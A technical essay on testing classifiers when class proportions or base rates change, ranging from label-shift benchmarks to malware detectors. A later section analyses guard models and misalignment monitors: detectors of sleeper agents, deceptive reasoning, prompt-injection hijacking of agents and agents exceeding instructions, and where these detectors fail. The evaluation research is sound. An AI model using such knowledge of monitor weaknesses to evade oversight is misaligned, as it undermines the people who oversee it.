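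A grid becomes unwieldy with many classes, so researchers draw class mixes uniformly from all possible ones. *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025) does this for five classes, with 1,000 samples of 500 items each, and describes it as a stress test. In 31% of such draws, a single class makes up more than half of the sample.

The last common design resamples the training data to give it a long tail, with each class smaller than the one before by a constant factor. If the largest of ten classes has 5,000 examples and the factor is 0.63, the smallest has about 80. The test set usually has equal numbers of examples in each class. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) makes the test harder by giving the test set a long tail too, but with the classes in a different order, so that a class can be rare in training and common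 in testing.

### Scores that the original test already determines

Suppose a classifier gets a share a<sub>k</sub> of class k right, and class k makes up a share q<sub>k</sub> of the resampled test set. Its expected accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_k q_k\,a_k$$

This is the two-class accuracy formula extended to any number of classes. Random resampling leaves every a<sub>k</sub> unchanged on average, and the original test already measured them. A graph of the bank detector's accuracy at 21 base rates would therefore contain only two measurements, the TPR and the specificity, plus some sampling noise.

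*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) gives a similar analysis for any groups whose proportions change. The change in average error depends on how much the proportions shift, how much the groups' error rates differ, and whether the harder groups become more common.

*Robust Satisficing Ensemble* presents its test as one of robustness to adversarial shifts. The test uses film reviews with five levels of sentiment and questions of six types. If a fixed classifier is 55% accurate overall and 25% accurate on the hardest class, it will score about 40% when the test set is halfway between the original mix and that class alone. At the most severe setting, its score is its accuracy on one class, and a program that gave every review that label would score 100%.

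Averaging over random mixes makes them even less informative about a fixed classifier. Dirichlet draws with the same α for every class average out to equal class proportions, so the expected accuracy is the average of the a<sub>k</sub>, however extreme the individual draws. In RLSbench, the draws average out to the original mix, so a fixed classifier's expected accuracy stays the same as severity increases, and only the spread of the results grows.

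The same reasoning applies to long-tailed benchmarks. Their balanced test sets measure balanced accuracy, which a researcher could calculate from any test set with enough examples of every class.

### Methods that adapt to the test data

When a method uses the test data as a group, its error rates can depend on the class mix, and only an experiment can show how much.

Veilleux and colleagues found an example in few-shot learning, where a model has to recognise new classes from a handful of labelled examples. Inductive methods classify each test image separately, while transductive methods classify a whole batch jointly, which had seemed to improve accuracy considerably. But the standard benchmarks always used batches with equal numbers of each class, and some methods assumed this. PT-MAP, for example, forces its predictions to be spread equally over the classes. With 75 images and five classes,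 it assigns 15 images to each, so if 35 images belong to one class, it mislabels at least 20 of them.

They replaced the equal batches with Dirichlet draws (α = 2) and averaged the accuracy over 10,000 tasks. These are the results on a small version of ImageNet, with five labelled images per class:

| Method | Equal classes | Random mixes |
|---|---:|---:|
| SimpleShot (inductive) | 80.1% | 80.1% |
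| LaplacianShot | 82.1% | 81.6% |
| BD-CSPN | 82.0% | 80.2% |
| TIM | 83.9% | 79.8% |
| PT-MAP | 85.3% | 67.1% |

The inductive methods showed no significant change, as the formula implies. Among the transductive methods, the best on equal classes became the worst. TIM has a penalty that favours equal classes, and its original form lost up to 20 points. The table shows a smaller loss because Veilleux and colleagues tuned the penalty's strength on other random mixes. Their own method, which has a more flexible penalty, reached 82.5%, although it was also tuned on random mixes.

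The balanced benchmark was misleading here, and resampling its classes exposed the problem without any new data. The resampled benchmark is still useful even though no real application has Dirichlet-distributed classes, because a method that fails on moderately unequal batches will fail on most real ones.

*Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2025) criticises similar assumptions in a newer field, the testing of methods that adjust image-and-text models during use. In practice, a user may list many possible classes when only a few occur in a batch, as with patches cut from one satellite image. Successive images from a car's camera tend to show the same things.

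### RLSbench and domain adaptation

Domain adaptation trains a model on labelled data from one source and unlabelled data from the target population. Researchers had mostly tested it on datasets whose class proportions barely differed between source and target. Garg and colleagues therefore artificially changed the class proportions in datasets whose inputs already differed naturally, such as photographs from different collections or scans from different hospitals. They call this combination relaxed label shift because the distribution of inputs within each class may also change somewhat.

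RLSbench contains 14 datasets of images, text and tables, which give 56 pairs of source and target. Each pair appears with the original target class mix and with Dirichlet draws at four levels of severity, all with two random seeds, making 560 pairs in total. Garg and colleagues changed only the target mix because a developer can often choose the training mix but has little control over the mix in use. At the most severe level, if a dataset has two equal classes, about a third of the draws from their formula would leave one class with less than 1% of the examples.

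The 13 adaptation methods tested often beat a model trained on the source data alone when the class mix changed little or not at all, but often fell below it when the change was more severe. The exception was Noisy Student, which trains on the model's own predictions for the target data.

An example shows why this happens to methods that try to make source and target data indistinguishable to the classifier. Suppose half of the source images show cats, but only 10% of the target images do. If the method succeeds perfectly, the classifier will predict "cat" equally often in both sets. A classifier that labels every source image correctly would then label half of the target images as cats, so at least 40% of its target predictions would be wrong. Earlier research had shown such failures for this family of methods, and *RLSbench* found them in all the popular families.

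During training, the proposed fix balances the classes in both the source and target data, using the model's current predictions in place of the missing target labels. After training, it estimates the target class mix and adjusts the predictions for it. Garg and colleagues report that this often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points under large shifts in the class mix and changed it by less than 0.5 points when the mix did not shift.

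Even with the fix, no method was best on every type of data. FixMatch did best on images, CDANN on tables, and the source-only model with corrected predictions on text. Some of the apparent progress in earlier papers may have come from weak baselines, since the source-only models in RLSbench were more accurate than previously published ones. Using target labels to decide when to stop training, which a real user could not do, changed accuracy by about 2 points on images and 8 on tables.

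RLSbench provides much better evidence than a purely resampled test because its inputs also change. But it draws the new class mix independently of the change in inputs, and in practice the two often change together. Garg and colleagues give the example of COVID-19, where the share of positive cases changed along with patients' ages, treatments and the virus itself. They advise readers to interpret results on any benchmark cautiously.

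### Gains from restoring the class balance

A method can do well on a benchmark merely because it moves the training class mix closer to the test mix. On long-tailed benchmarks, the test classes are known to be equally common, so a simple correction for the new base rates can raise accuracy without improving what the network has learned, as it did in experiments by Sipka and colleagues. A new method has to beat the corrected model to show that it does more than adjust for base rates.

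The effect is harder to notice when a method changes the class mix by accident. Mixup trains a model on weighted averages of random pairs of examples, averaging both the inputs and the labels. Selective mixup combines only certain pairs, such as examples from different classes, and had produced impressive results on several robustness benchmarks. In *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup*, Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2024) pointed out that choosing the pairs also resamples the data. If 78 of 100 examples are negative and every example is paired with one from the other class, the partners are 78 positives and 22 negatives, so the 200 examples together contain 100 of each class.

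They separated the two effects by selecting the same pairs but training on the examples without mixing them. They did this on five datasets that had previously shown gains:

- On Waterbirds, where the background of a photograph usually matches the type of bird, the best selective mixup was no better than ordinary resampling. The largest combination of bird and background made up 73% of the training data and the smallest 1%, and both methods reduced this imbalance.
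- On online comments that a model had to classify as toxic or not, the best way of choosing pairs worked even better without mixing.
- On school yearbook portraits, mixing pairs from the same class helped. This doesn't change the class mix, so the gain came from the mixing itself.
- On titles of research papers in 172 categories, mixing and resampling both helped. Accuracy was higher the closer a method brought the training mix to the test mix, but fully equal classes overshot and did very badly.

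The fifth dataset, on hospital readmissions, is less convincing. The common class made up 78.2% of the training data and 66.5% of the later test data, and two of the best methods sampled it at 64.3%. But resampling to 50% also helped, even though 50% is further from the test proportion than the original 78.2%. Performance was measured by AUROC, which does not depend on the class proportions in the test data, so any gain must have come from ranking patients better. A closer match between the training and test proportions does not by itself explain a better ranking.

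Teney and colleagues found that the classes were closer to equal in the test data than in the training data in all five cases. In Waterbirds and the toxic comments, the scoring rule caused this, because accuracy on the worst group treats all groups as equally important. In the other three, the class mix happened to become more even over time. Any method that resamples towards equal classes would help in any such benchmark.

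They tested this explanation by reversing the yearbook data, training on portraits from after 1970 and testing on older ones, so that the classes became less equal. The methods that had previously helped now made results worse. This is only one dataset, but the explanation predicted the result and the test could have contradicted it. A developer who had chosen selective mixup for its benchmark results would have had no warning that it could make results worse.

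It is less certain how much of the reported improvement comes from resampling. Teney and colleagues attributed "much of" it to resampling in their 2023 preprint, but "some of" it in the published abstract. They also used datasets on which selective mixup was known to work, so the datasets are not a random sample of benchmarks.

### The subpopulation-shift benchmark

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, found a similar pattern on a larger scale. They compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets, using more than 10,000 models, and sorted the datasets by their main difficulty. An attribute here is something other than the class, such as the background of a photograph or the sex of a patient. In one experiment, they balanced the training data either for the whole network except its last layer, which learns the features, or for the last layer alone, which turns the features into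 a decision. The table gives the change in accuracy on the worst group, in percentage points:

| Main difficulty | Balanced features | Balanced last layer |
|---|---:|---:|
| An attribute predicts the class in training but not in testing | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Some classes are rare in training | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Some attributes are rare in training | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Some attributes are missing from training | −0.4 | −0.4 |

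Balancing the last layer helped a great deal with the first two problems but did not help with the others. Someone who saw only the class-imbalance results might conclude that the method makes models robust in general.

Part of the gain on rare classes probably comes from a change of threshold. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on a test set that contains only the hardest group, so it rewards catching more of a rare class and doesn't account for how common false alarms are. If each class is treated as a group, the bank's original detector scores 0.90 and the more cautious one 0.60. But when 1% of payments are fraudulent, 15% of the original detector's flags are right, compared with 55% of the cautious one's. Yang and colleagues found the same conflict in their data, where models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on their worst class. They warn that this is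 alarming in medical diagnosis.

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) subsamples text datasets to link each document's source, such as the place where a clinical note was written, to its class. It trains every method with the same strength of link, then tests over a range of links, including the opposite one. This can reveal whether a model relies on the source, which changing the class mix alone would not. But for a fixed model, the results across the range still follow from its accuracy on each combination of source and class.

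### Averages over base rates that may never occur

Averaging accuracy over many base rates hides how a detector performs at the rates that matter. A fixed detector's accuracy, averaged evenly over all base rates, equals its balanced accuracy, which is 0.925 for the bank's original detector and 0.80 for the cautious one. The original detector is also more accurate at 18 of the 21 base rates on the usual grid. But at the bank's actual rate of 1%, the cautious detector is more accurate (0.991 versus 0.950).

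Averaging over all base rates can similarly understate the errors that base-rate estimators make at low rates. An error of one percentage point in the FPR more than doubled the bank's estimate when the true rate was 1%, but it adds an average error of only 0.6 points across all base rates.

González and colleagues acknowledge that critics have called the artificial-prevalence protocol unrealistic. One alternative is to divide dated records into periods and keep the base rate that occurs in each. They note that there are often too few periods for firm conclusions, that suitable datasets are rare and expensive, and that the base rate may hardly change.

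If a bank's fraud rate has varied little, its past records are a poor test of a method for estimating that rate. Suppose the rate stays between 0.8% and 1.2%. A program that always outputs 1% is then never wrong by more than 0.2 percentage points, while an adjusted estimate from 10,000 payments has a margin of error of about 0.5 points. The program would usually be more accurate, even though it is useless for detecting a change. The bank needs the estimator for the month when fraud suddenly triples, and its past records may contain no such month.

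Testing estimators at unusual base rates is the right approach, though an overall average is a poor summary of the results. With resampling, the researcher knows the true class mix exactly and nothing else has changed, so any error beyond sampling noise comes from the estimator or the classifier it uses. Lipton and colleagues also used artificial shifts to check a method for detecting changes in the class mix. On handwritten digits, the method raised false alarms at the intended rate when they deleted nothing. It detected the change more reliably as they deleted more of the fives from the training data and as the underlying classifier improved. Natural data could not have shown this so clearly, because nobody would know for sure when the mix had changed.

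Passing such a test is necessary, but it does not show that an estimator will be reliable under other kinds of shift. When González and colleagues simulated other kinds, many estimators that had been reliable under label shift became unreliable, and none was reliable under every kind.

### Results on natural shifts

Class resampling is not a general test of robustness, because classifiers can lose accuracy even when the class proportions stay the same. Researchers repeated CIFAR-10 by gathering new images with the original procedure. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, notes that most classifiers lose 6 to 10 percentage points of accuracy on the new images, although their class proportions match those of the old ones. Resampling the old test set to match the new proportions would have predicted no loss.

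The 2026 study labels each test by its kind of shift, such as repeated data collection, a change of artistic style, or an attribute that stops predicting the class. In one test, different customers wrote the reviews, so vocabulary, sentence length and the distribution of star ratings all changed together. These labels make it harder to mistake success on one kind of shift for general robustness, but they do not show how much each change contributed to a loss in performance when several occur at once.

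In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues studied calibration under natural shifts. They trained 420 models for eight tasks and tested them on images from other places, populations, scanners or laboratories. In four of the tasks, the class proportions changed too. Most earlier studies of calibration under shift used artificially corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones.

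A recalibration method called EBS had the best published results on corrupted images. Unlike its competitors, it also used a set of unrelated pictures, here photographs of textures, when fitting the correction. When Roschewitz and colleagues gave the other methods the same pictures, they found no significant difference between the methods, and simple temperature scaling did at least as well as EBS. The improvement came from the extra pictures, of which there were about a tenth as many as the ordinary calibration images. For combinations of several models, however, the extra pictures often made calibration worse.

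Better calibration on the new data often came with worse calibration on the original data. This trade-off is a problem for a hospital that doesn't know whether its patients will differ from those in the training data. A change in the base rate alone creates the same conflict, because the same probabilities can't be calibrated at two different base rates unless the model separates the classes perfectly.

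The study did not correct for the new class proportions, for example with the weighted Platt scaling that Godau and colleagues tested on resampled medical images, so it doesn't show whether that correction would also work when the scanner and the patients change. For chest X-rays, the scanner, the patients and the prevalence all changed at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the total error each change caused. Resampling the original X-rays to the new prevalence would show how much error the change in prevalence produces on its own.

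## Classifiers that detect rare harmful prompts and model behaviour

Companies that run language models use classifiers called guard models to flag harmful requests and replies. They use similar classifiers, often called monitors, to flag misbehaviour by the model, such as deceiving a user. Harmful cases are usually much rarer in ordinary traffic than in the classifiers' test sets.

Suppose one message in 10,000 is harmful and a guard model has a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.01. In a million messages, it catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones and flags 9,999 harmless ones, so its precision is about 0.9%. The FPR would have to be just under 0.0001, about a hundred times lower, for half of its flags to be right.

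### Test sets and headline metrics

Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, list the class counts of their own test set, Iris, and of ten public ones. These are some of them:

| Test set | Harmful | Safe | Share harmful |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Iris, requests | 1,479 | 1,716 | 46% |
| Iris, responses | 1,040 | 3,298 | 24% |
| OpenAI Moderation, requests | 522 | 1,158 | 31% |
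| BeaverTails, responses | 1,733 | 1,288 | 57% |
| XSTestHarm, responses | 78 | 368 | 17% |
| HarmBench, requests | 239 | 0 | 100% |

Tests of detectors for hijacked agents are similar. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as email, and an attacker can hijack it by planting instructions in what it reads. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and that none of the evaluations varied that share.

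A test needs many harmful examples to measure the TPR. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) balances harmful and benign items from seven benchmarks because a model that flags everything would score well on a test with only harmful items. A high share of harmful examples becomes a problem when a paper leads with a measure that depends on that share. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) leads with F1 on the unsafe class. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) uses F1 at a threshold of 0.5 and the area under the precision-recall curve. Ovalle and colleagues also lead with F1, but they add the share of harmful items each model catches when it may flag at most 5% of safe ones.

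Ovalle and colleagues also published F1 scores before and after balancing the public test sets by duplicating items from the smaller class. On the OpenAI Moderation requests, after they had removed items whose labels conflicted with their policy, 390 harmful and 1,128 safe ones remained. Two guard models scored:

| | F1, original mix | F1, balanced |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 0.743 | 0.750 |
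| Shieldstral | 0.733 | 0.886 |

These F1 scores imply that Shieldstral caught about 99% of the harmful requests and flagged about 25% of the safe ones, while GPT-OSS-Safeguard caught about 60% and flagged roughly 1%. If 1% of requests were harmful, Shieldstral's precision would be about 4% and GPT-OSS-Safeguard's roughly 40%. Balancing made the test even less like ordinary traffic and turned a near tie into a large lead for Shieldstral, despite its far higher rate of false alarms.

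Hu shows the same dependence using a loss that combines false alarms and misses. Of six openly available language models, Qwen2.5-32B is the most accurate on the balanced test, with an FPR of 0.19 and a miss rate of 0.09. OLMo-2-7B misses 54% of harmful items, but its FPR is only 0.10, and Hu finds that it has the lowest loss of the six when 5% of content or less is harmful. If both errors are weighted equally, though, flagging nothing would give an even lower loss at those rates. A guard model is worth running on rare harms only if a miss is much worse than a false alarm, and if the difference is large enough, Qwen is again the better choice.

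### Figures from real traffic

Developers seldom publish how often their classifiers flag ordinary messages, but Anthropic has done so. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the company's newer system for blocking dangerous requests refused 0.05% of production traffic. The figure for the first version was 0.38%, but Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes this figure as an increase in refusals of harmless queries, so the two may not be strictly comparable. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the increase was not statistically significant.

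A system's refusal rate puts an upper limit on its false positive rate and, if the share of harmful messages is known, on the fraction of refusals that were right. It doesn't show what that fraction actually was. A system that refuses 5 messages in 10,000 can't have a false positive rate much above 0.0005 on that traffic. If only one message in 10,000 is harmful, at most one refusal in five is right, even if the system catches every harmful message.

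At its default threshold, Iris Content Guard flagged 11.6% of the safe requests in its own test. It would probably flag a much smaller share of ordinary messages, because many of the test's safe requests are deliberately borderline. A benchmark's FPR, like its base rate, can therefore be misleading. Ovalle and colleagues warn that the FPR in production may differ and advise users to set thresholds using their own conversations.

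Models also seem to misbehave rarely in normal use. OpenAI has monitored tens of millions of records of its internal coding agents' work. AI News' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that the most common kinds of misbehaviour each affected less than 1% of the traffic.

That is well below the 8.1% in the test set of *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of agents that go beyond their instructions. *StepShield* treats this rate as realistic. Its best detector, a language model acting as judge, has a TPR of 0.954, an FPR of 0.056 and a precision of about 0.60. At a base rate of 1%, the same error rates would give a precision of 0.15. Another detector, based on fixed patterns, catches 86% of the rogue agents but also flags 78% of the others. Its precision is 0.089, barely above the 0.081 that random flagging would give.

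A published precision is hard to use without the base rate at which it was measured. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, as AEI reports it, gives the monitor of its models' reasoning a precision of 81% and a recall of 84%. The monitor found deceptive reasoning in about 4.8% of responses from an older model, o3, and 2.1% of those from GPT-5. If the 81% applies at a base rate of 4.8%, the same monitor would have a precision of about 64% at 2.1%.

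### AUROC for misalignment detectors

Anthropic once reported AUROCs of about 0.97 to 0.99 for detectors of sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. Such numbers are impressive, but they average over every FPR, and a detector of rare misbehaviour is useful only at very low ones. The TPRs behind Anthropic's main result look less reassuring once they are converted to precision:

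| FPR | TPR | Precision, 1 case in 100 | Precision, 1 case in 10,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 26% | 72% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 89% | 47% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 97% | 16% | 0.2% |

The argument against relying on AUROC here comes from research on privacy attacks, in which an attacker tries to extract a secret about a person from a system trained on personal data. An attack that confidently reveals the secret of one person in a thousand is a serious threat, even if it is no better than chance on everyone else. It can have the same AUROC as an attack that is slightly better than chance on everyone, which is not a serious threat. Privacy researchers started reporting the TPR at fixed, very low FPRs, which made published attacks easier to compare.

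Misalignment detectors can differ in the same way. Suppose one detector finds 20% of misbehaviour without any false alarms and ranks the remaining cases at random. A second scores misbehaviour slightly higher on average, and its scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation in both classes. Both have an AUROC of 0.60, but at an FPR of 0.1%, the first finds about 20% of the misbehaviour and the second finds 0.3%.

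The proposal is to report the TPR at FPRs of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and to plot the ROC curve with logarithmic axes, because FPRs below 0.1% take up only a thousandth of the width of an ordinary plot. This seems right to me but incomplete. If only one message in 10,000 is harmful, even an FPR of 0.1% is about ten times too high for half the flags to be right.

Comparisons of guard models show how much can change at low FPRs. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model that Ovalle and colleagues prompted with their policy, nearly matches Iris Content Guard in F1 on requests (88.5% against 88.8%):

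| Safe requests flagged, at most | DeepSeek catches | Iris Content Guard catches |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 87.3% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 46.6% | 78.6% |

DeepSeek reasons in writing before it gives a verdict, and the scores of such models cluster near 0 and 1. Raising the threshold then makes the classifier miss many more harmful requests at once. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found a more extreme case, a reasoning guard with 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, which kept only about a tenth of its recall at an FPR of 1%. A good result at an FPR of 5% is therefore weak evidence of performance at 0.01%, and the Iris test, with 1,716 safe requests, is far too small to measure an FPR that low.

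### Calibration of guard models

In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 datasets and found that the models tended to be overconfident. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.144 for requests and 0.114 for responses. Llama-Guard's ECE ranged from 0.09 on OpenAI Moderation to 0.68 on HarmBench. The class mix probably contributed to this range, because HarmBench's requests are all harmful, so every error is a miss.

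Some newer models do better. Lek and colleagues report an average ECE of 0.088 for their LLaDA-Guard, compared with 0.138 for the widely used Qwen3Guard. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports an ECE of 0.043 for a guard that outputs only a label, and 0.015 after temperature scaling. Hu measured 0.126 to 0.368 for six general-purpose models and an average of about 0.13 for four dedicated guards. The test sets differ, so these numbers can't be used to rank the models.

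All of these studies calculate ECE from a model's confidence in whichever answer it chose, and Hu's results show how strongly that depends on the class mix:

| Model | ECE, harmful items | ECE, benign items | ECE, balanced test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

If traffic were almost entirely benign and its benign messages resembled those in the test, each model's ECE would be close to its figure for benign items. Llama's ECE would double and OLMo's would halve.

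Hu reduced the general-purpose models' ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 using a single temperature per model, but this calibrates them for a balanced test. If a guard calibrated on balanced data gives a message a 95% probability of being harmful, the odds formula lowers that to about 0.2% when one message in 10,000 is harmful.

The guard could have a low ECE on real traffic despite this error. Suppose it flags 1% of messages with 95% confidence, almost all of them wrongly, and is perfectly calibrated on the rest. Its ECE is only about 0.01, because so few messages are flagged. Checking calibration separately on the flagged messages would reveal the problem.

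LLaDA-Guard estimates a likelihood ratio, which measures how well a text fits the label "unsafe" compared with "safe". It converts this ratio to a probability by assuming that both classes are equally common. If only one text in 10,000 were unsafe, a user would subtract 9.2 from the log-odds. Lek and colleagues keep the threshold at 0.5 and note that the real ratio of unsafe to safe texts is often unknown.

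### Holding out whole datasets

Correcting for the base rate assumes that a classifier's error rates stay the same on new messages. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested this assumption on linear probes, simple classifiers that used a language model's internal activations to detect malicious prompts, including attempts to hijack agents. The 105,000 examples came from 18 public datasets, and 47% were malicious.

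Fomin first used ordinary cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on four fifths of the examples and tests on the rest, so every dataset appears on both sides. He then trained on all datasets except one and tested on the one left out:

| Language model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, whole datasets held out |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
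| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Resampling the classes could not have revealed these losses, because it leaves the AUROC unchanged on average and the remaining examples still come from the datasets the classifier trained on.

A likely cause is that the classifiers partly learn to recognise the datasets. After Fomin merged two closely related ones, six of the 17 contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so an example's source often determines its label. A separate classifier identified an example's dataset 96.6% of the time. The problem also affects datasets that contain both classes. On one that was half malicious, accuracy on held-out examples was 94.5% when the classifier had trained on data from the same source and 69.1% when it had not.

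Some of the fall in AUROC may come from pooling, since a different classifier scores each held-out dataset and the classifiers' scores may not be on the same scale. But a user who has to choose one threshold in advance faces a similar difficulty. Fomin also tried seven remedies, including balancing the classes in training, and none eliminated the gap.

The false positive rate varied just as much. When tested on datasets held out entirely from training, the Llama-based classifier flagged 0.4% of the prompts in one benign dataset and 17.4% of the emails in another. At those rates, a million harmless messages would produce 4,000 and 174,000 false alarms respectively. Because the rate depends so much on the data, forecasting the classifier's precision requires harmless examples that resemble the traffic it will screen.

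Abbasi and colleagues measured this effect for hijacked agents. One of their detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, but at an attack rate of 2% its precision was 0.076, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. At an attack rate of 0.1%, its precision would be 0.004. Precision also depended on the type of negatives. At the 2% rate, it was 0.117 if all the negatives were ordinary sessions and 0.039 if all were hard negatives, which are harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks.

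They also trained detectors on one benchmark, AgentDrift, and tested them on another, AgentDojo, where the AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than chance. The same kinds of detector reached 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo itself. But even the best of these may have learned little about hijacking, because five fixed attack phrases appear in 99.6% of the successful attacks and in none of the harmless runs.

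AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that uses a language model to judge whether an agent's latest action serves the user's goal, was not trained on either benchmark. It reached an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo, although its developer, Meta, had already evaluated it on that benchmark. Using an open model and its standard decision rule, it would still have a precision of only about 10% at a 2% attack rate.

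## How to design and report a test for a different base rate

Researchers disagree, most explicitly in malware detection, about whether a test set should have the same base rate as deployment. In *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) require the share of malware in the test data to be as close as possible to its share in the wild, a rule carried over from the original *TESSERACT* (2018). Brabec and colleagues consider this rule unnecessary and sometimes harmful. They would keep every test case, measure the TPR and FPR as precisely as possible, and use them to calculate precision for any base rate of interest.

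### What matching costs

A matched test is easy to read because nobody has to convert its precision or F1. Kan and colleagues show that an unmatched test can inflate precision. When they randomly deleted harmless Android apps until malware made up 90% of the test set, precision rose while recall stayed about the same. This follows from the precision formula, so the experiment is a good argument against quoting unconverted precision, but it doesn't show that matching is better than calculation.

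Matching also requires choosing one base rate, and the right one is often uncertain. Kan and colleagues cite estimates of the share of malware among Android apps that run from about 6% to 16%, and settle on 10%. A test matched to that rate would give a precision of 67% for a detector with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, but the same detector's precision would be 53% at a base rate of 6% and 77% at 16%.

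The larger problem is lost data. Suppose a test set has 1,000 positives and 10,000 negatives, and the deployment base rate is 0.1%. Deleting positives to match that rate leaves about 10 of them. The standard error of a TPR of 0.90 then grows from about 0.01 to about 0.09, and the FPR estimate is no better than before. Copying the negatives until there are 999,000 of them would keep all the positives but add no information. Software that treats the copies as independent cases would also report a margin of error for the FPR that is ten times too small.

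Deleting negatives is risky too. Brabec and colleagues used a neural network to find agama lizards in ImageNet's validation images, where they make up 0.1%. They estimated precision-recall curves for a base rate of 1% in two ways, by converting the results from all the images and by deleting negatives at random until 5,000 images remained. They repeated the deletion 30 times, and the curves varied considerably from one draw to the next.

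### How errors in the two rates affect precision

At a given base rate, precision depends only on the ratio of FPR to TPR, so relative errors in the two rates matter more than absolute ones. Let h be the margin of error of each rate, meaning half the width of its confidence interval. Brabec and colleagues prove that, whatever the base rate,

$$\text{highest precision} - \text{lowest precision} \;\le\; \max\left(\frac{h_{\text{TPR}}}{\text{TPR}},\; \frac{h_{\text{FPR}}}{\text{FPR}}\right)$$

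The upper limit for precision comes from the top of the TPR's interval and the bottom of the FPR's, and the lower limit comes from the opposite ends. If both intervals have 95% confidence and come from separate cases, the range for precision has a confidence level of at least 0.95², or about 90%.

In their example, a classifier has a TPR of 0.60 ± 0.06 and an FPR of 0.001 ± 0.0001. Both relative errors are 10%, so the range for precision is at most 0.10 wide. A margin of 0.0005 on the FPR would still be small in absolute terms, but it is a relative error of 50% and raises the bound to 0.50. The bound is loose when the two relative errors differ this much, and the exact maximum width is 0.31. It occurs at a base rate of about one in 690, where the precision could be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.66.

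The bank's balanced test has the same weakness. With 1,000 frauds and 1,000 genuine payments, the relative error is about 2% for the TPR and 27% for the FPR. At a base rate of 1%, precision could be from 12% to 20%. If the measured rates stayed the same, testing another 9,000 genuine payments would narrow this range to between 14% and 17%, while testing another 9,000 frauds instead would barely change it.

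When false alarms are rare, the relative error of the FPR is roughly 2 divided by the square root of their number. Ten false alarms give an error of about 60%, and reducing the error to 10% takes about 400. An analyst can therefore plan a test by estimating how many false alarms it will produce.

*On the impact of dataset size and class imbalance* (2022) tested malware detectors at many class ratios and found no significant change in its estimates of real-world performance beyond eight harmless files per malicious one. At that ratio, a test with 5,000 malicious files needs 40,000 harmless ones, while matching a malware share of 3% would take over 150,000. This saving is worthwhile if the test still has enough harmless files to estimate the FPR. At an FPR of 0.1%, 40,000 harmless files produce about 40 false alarms, but a test with 100 malicious and 800 harmless files, which has the same ratio,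 would produce about one.

### What only a natural sample reveals

Calculating precision for a different base rate assumes that, within each class, the test cases resemble those in deployment. Brabec and Machlica advised making test data resemble the true distribution as closely as possible, "ideally without any sampling at all", with the precision formula as a fallback. An unsampled test set has the right base rate and, more importantly, contains the kinds of positives and negatives that the classifier will encounter in deployment.

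Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, measured how much this can matter. Researchers usually train and test malware detectors on records of programs running in a sandbox, an isolated environment for observing suspicious software. Kaya and colleagues also obtained about a million records from customers' computers, which an anti-malware company had collected. They set the FPR to 1% throughout:

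| Training data | Test data | TPR |
|---|---|---:|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | 95% |
| Sandbox | Sandbox, with a realistic mix of programs | 60% |
| Sandbox | Customers' computers | 17% |
| Customers' computers | Customers' computers | 49% |

Much of the first drop occurs because simpler checks on a real computer catch the obvious malware before it reaches the detector, so the remaining programs are harder to classify. The second drop occurs because programs behave differently in a sandbox than on a real computer. For example, some malware stops early when it detects a sandbox, so detectors learn to treat very short records as suspicious, but this clue is absent on real computers.

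Resampling the sandbox records to 1% malware would have left the TPR at 95% and given a precision of 49%. With the TPR from customers' computers, the precision is 15%, and the detector misses 83% of the malware.

Time has a similar effect in Kan and colleagues' data. They trained Drebin, an Android malware detector, on data with 10% malware and tested it on later apps. Its F1 was 0.47 when malware made up 10% of the test data and 0.53 when it made up 90%. When they ignored dates and split the apps at random, F1 was 0.85 with 10% malware. For this detector, testing on later apps changed F1 far more than changing the class mix did.

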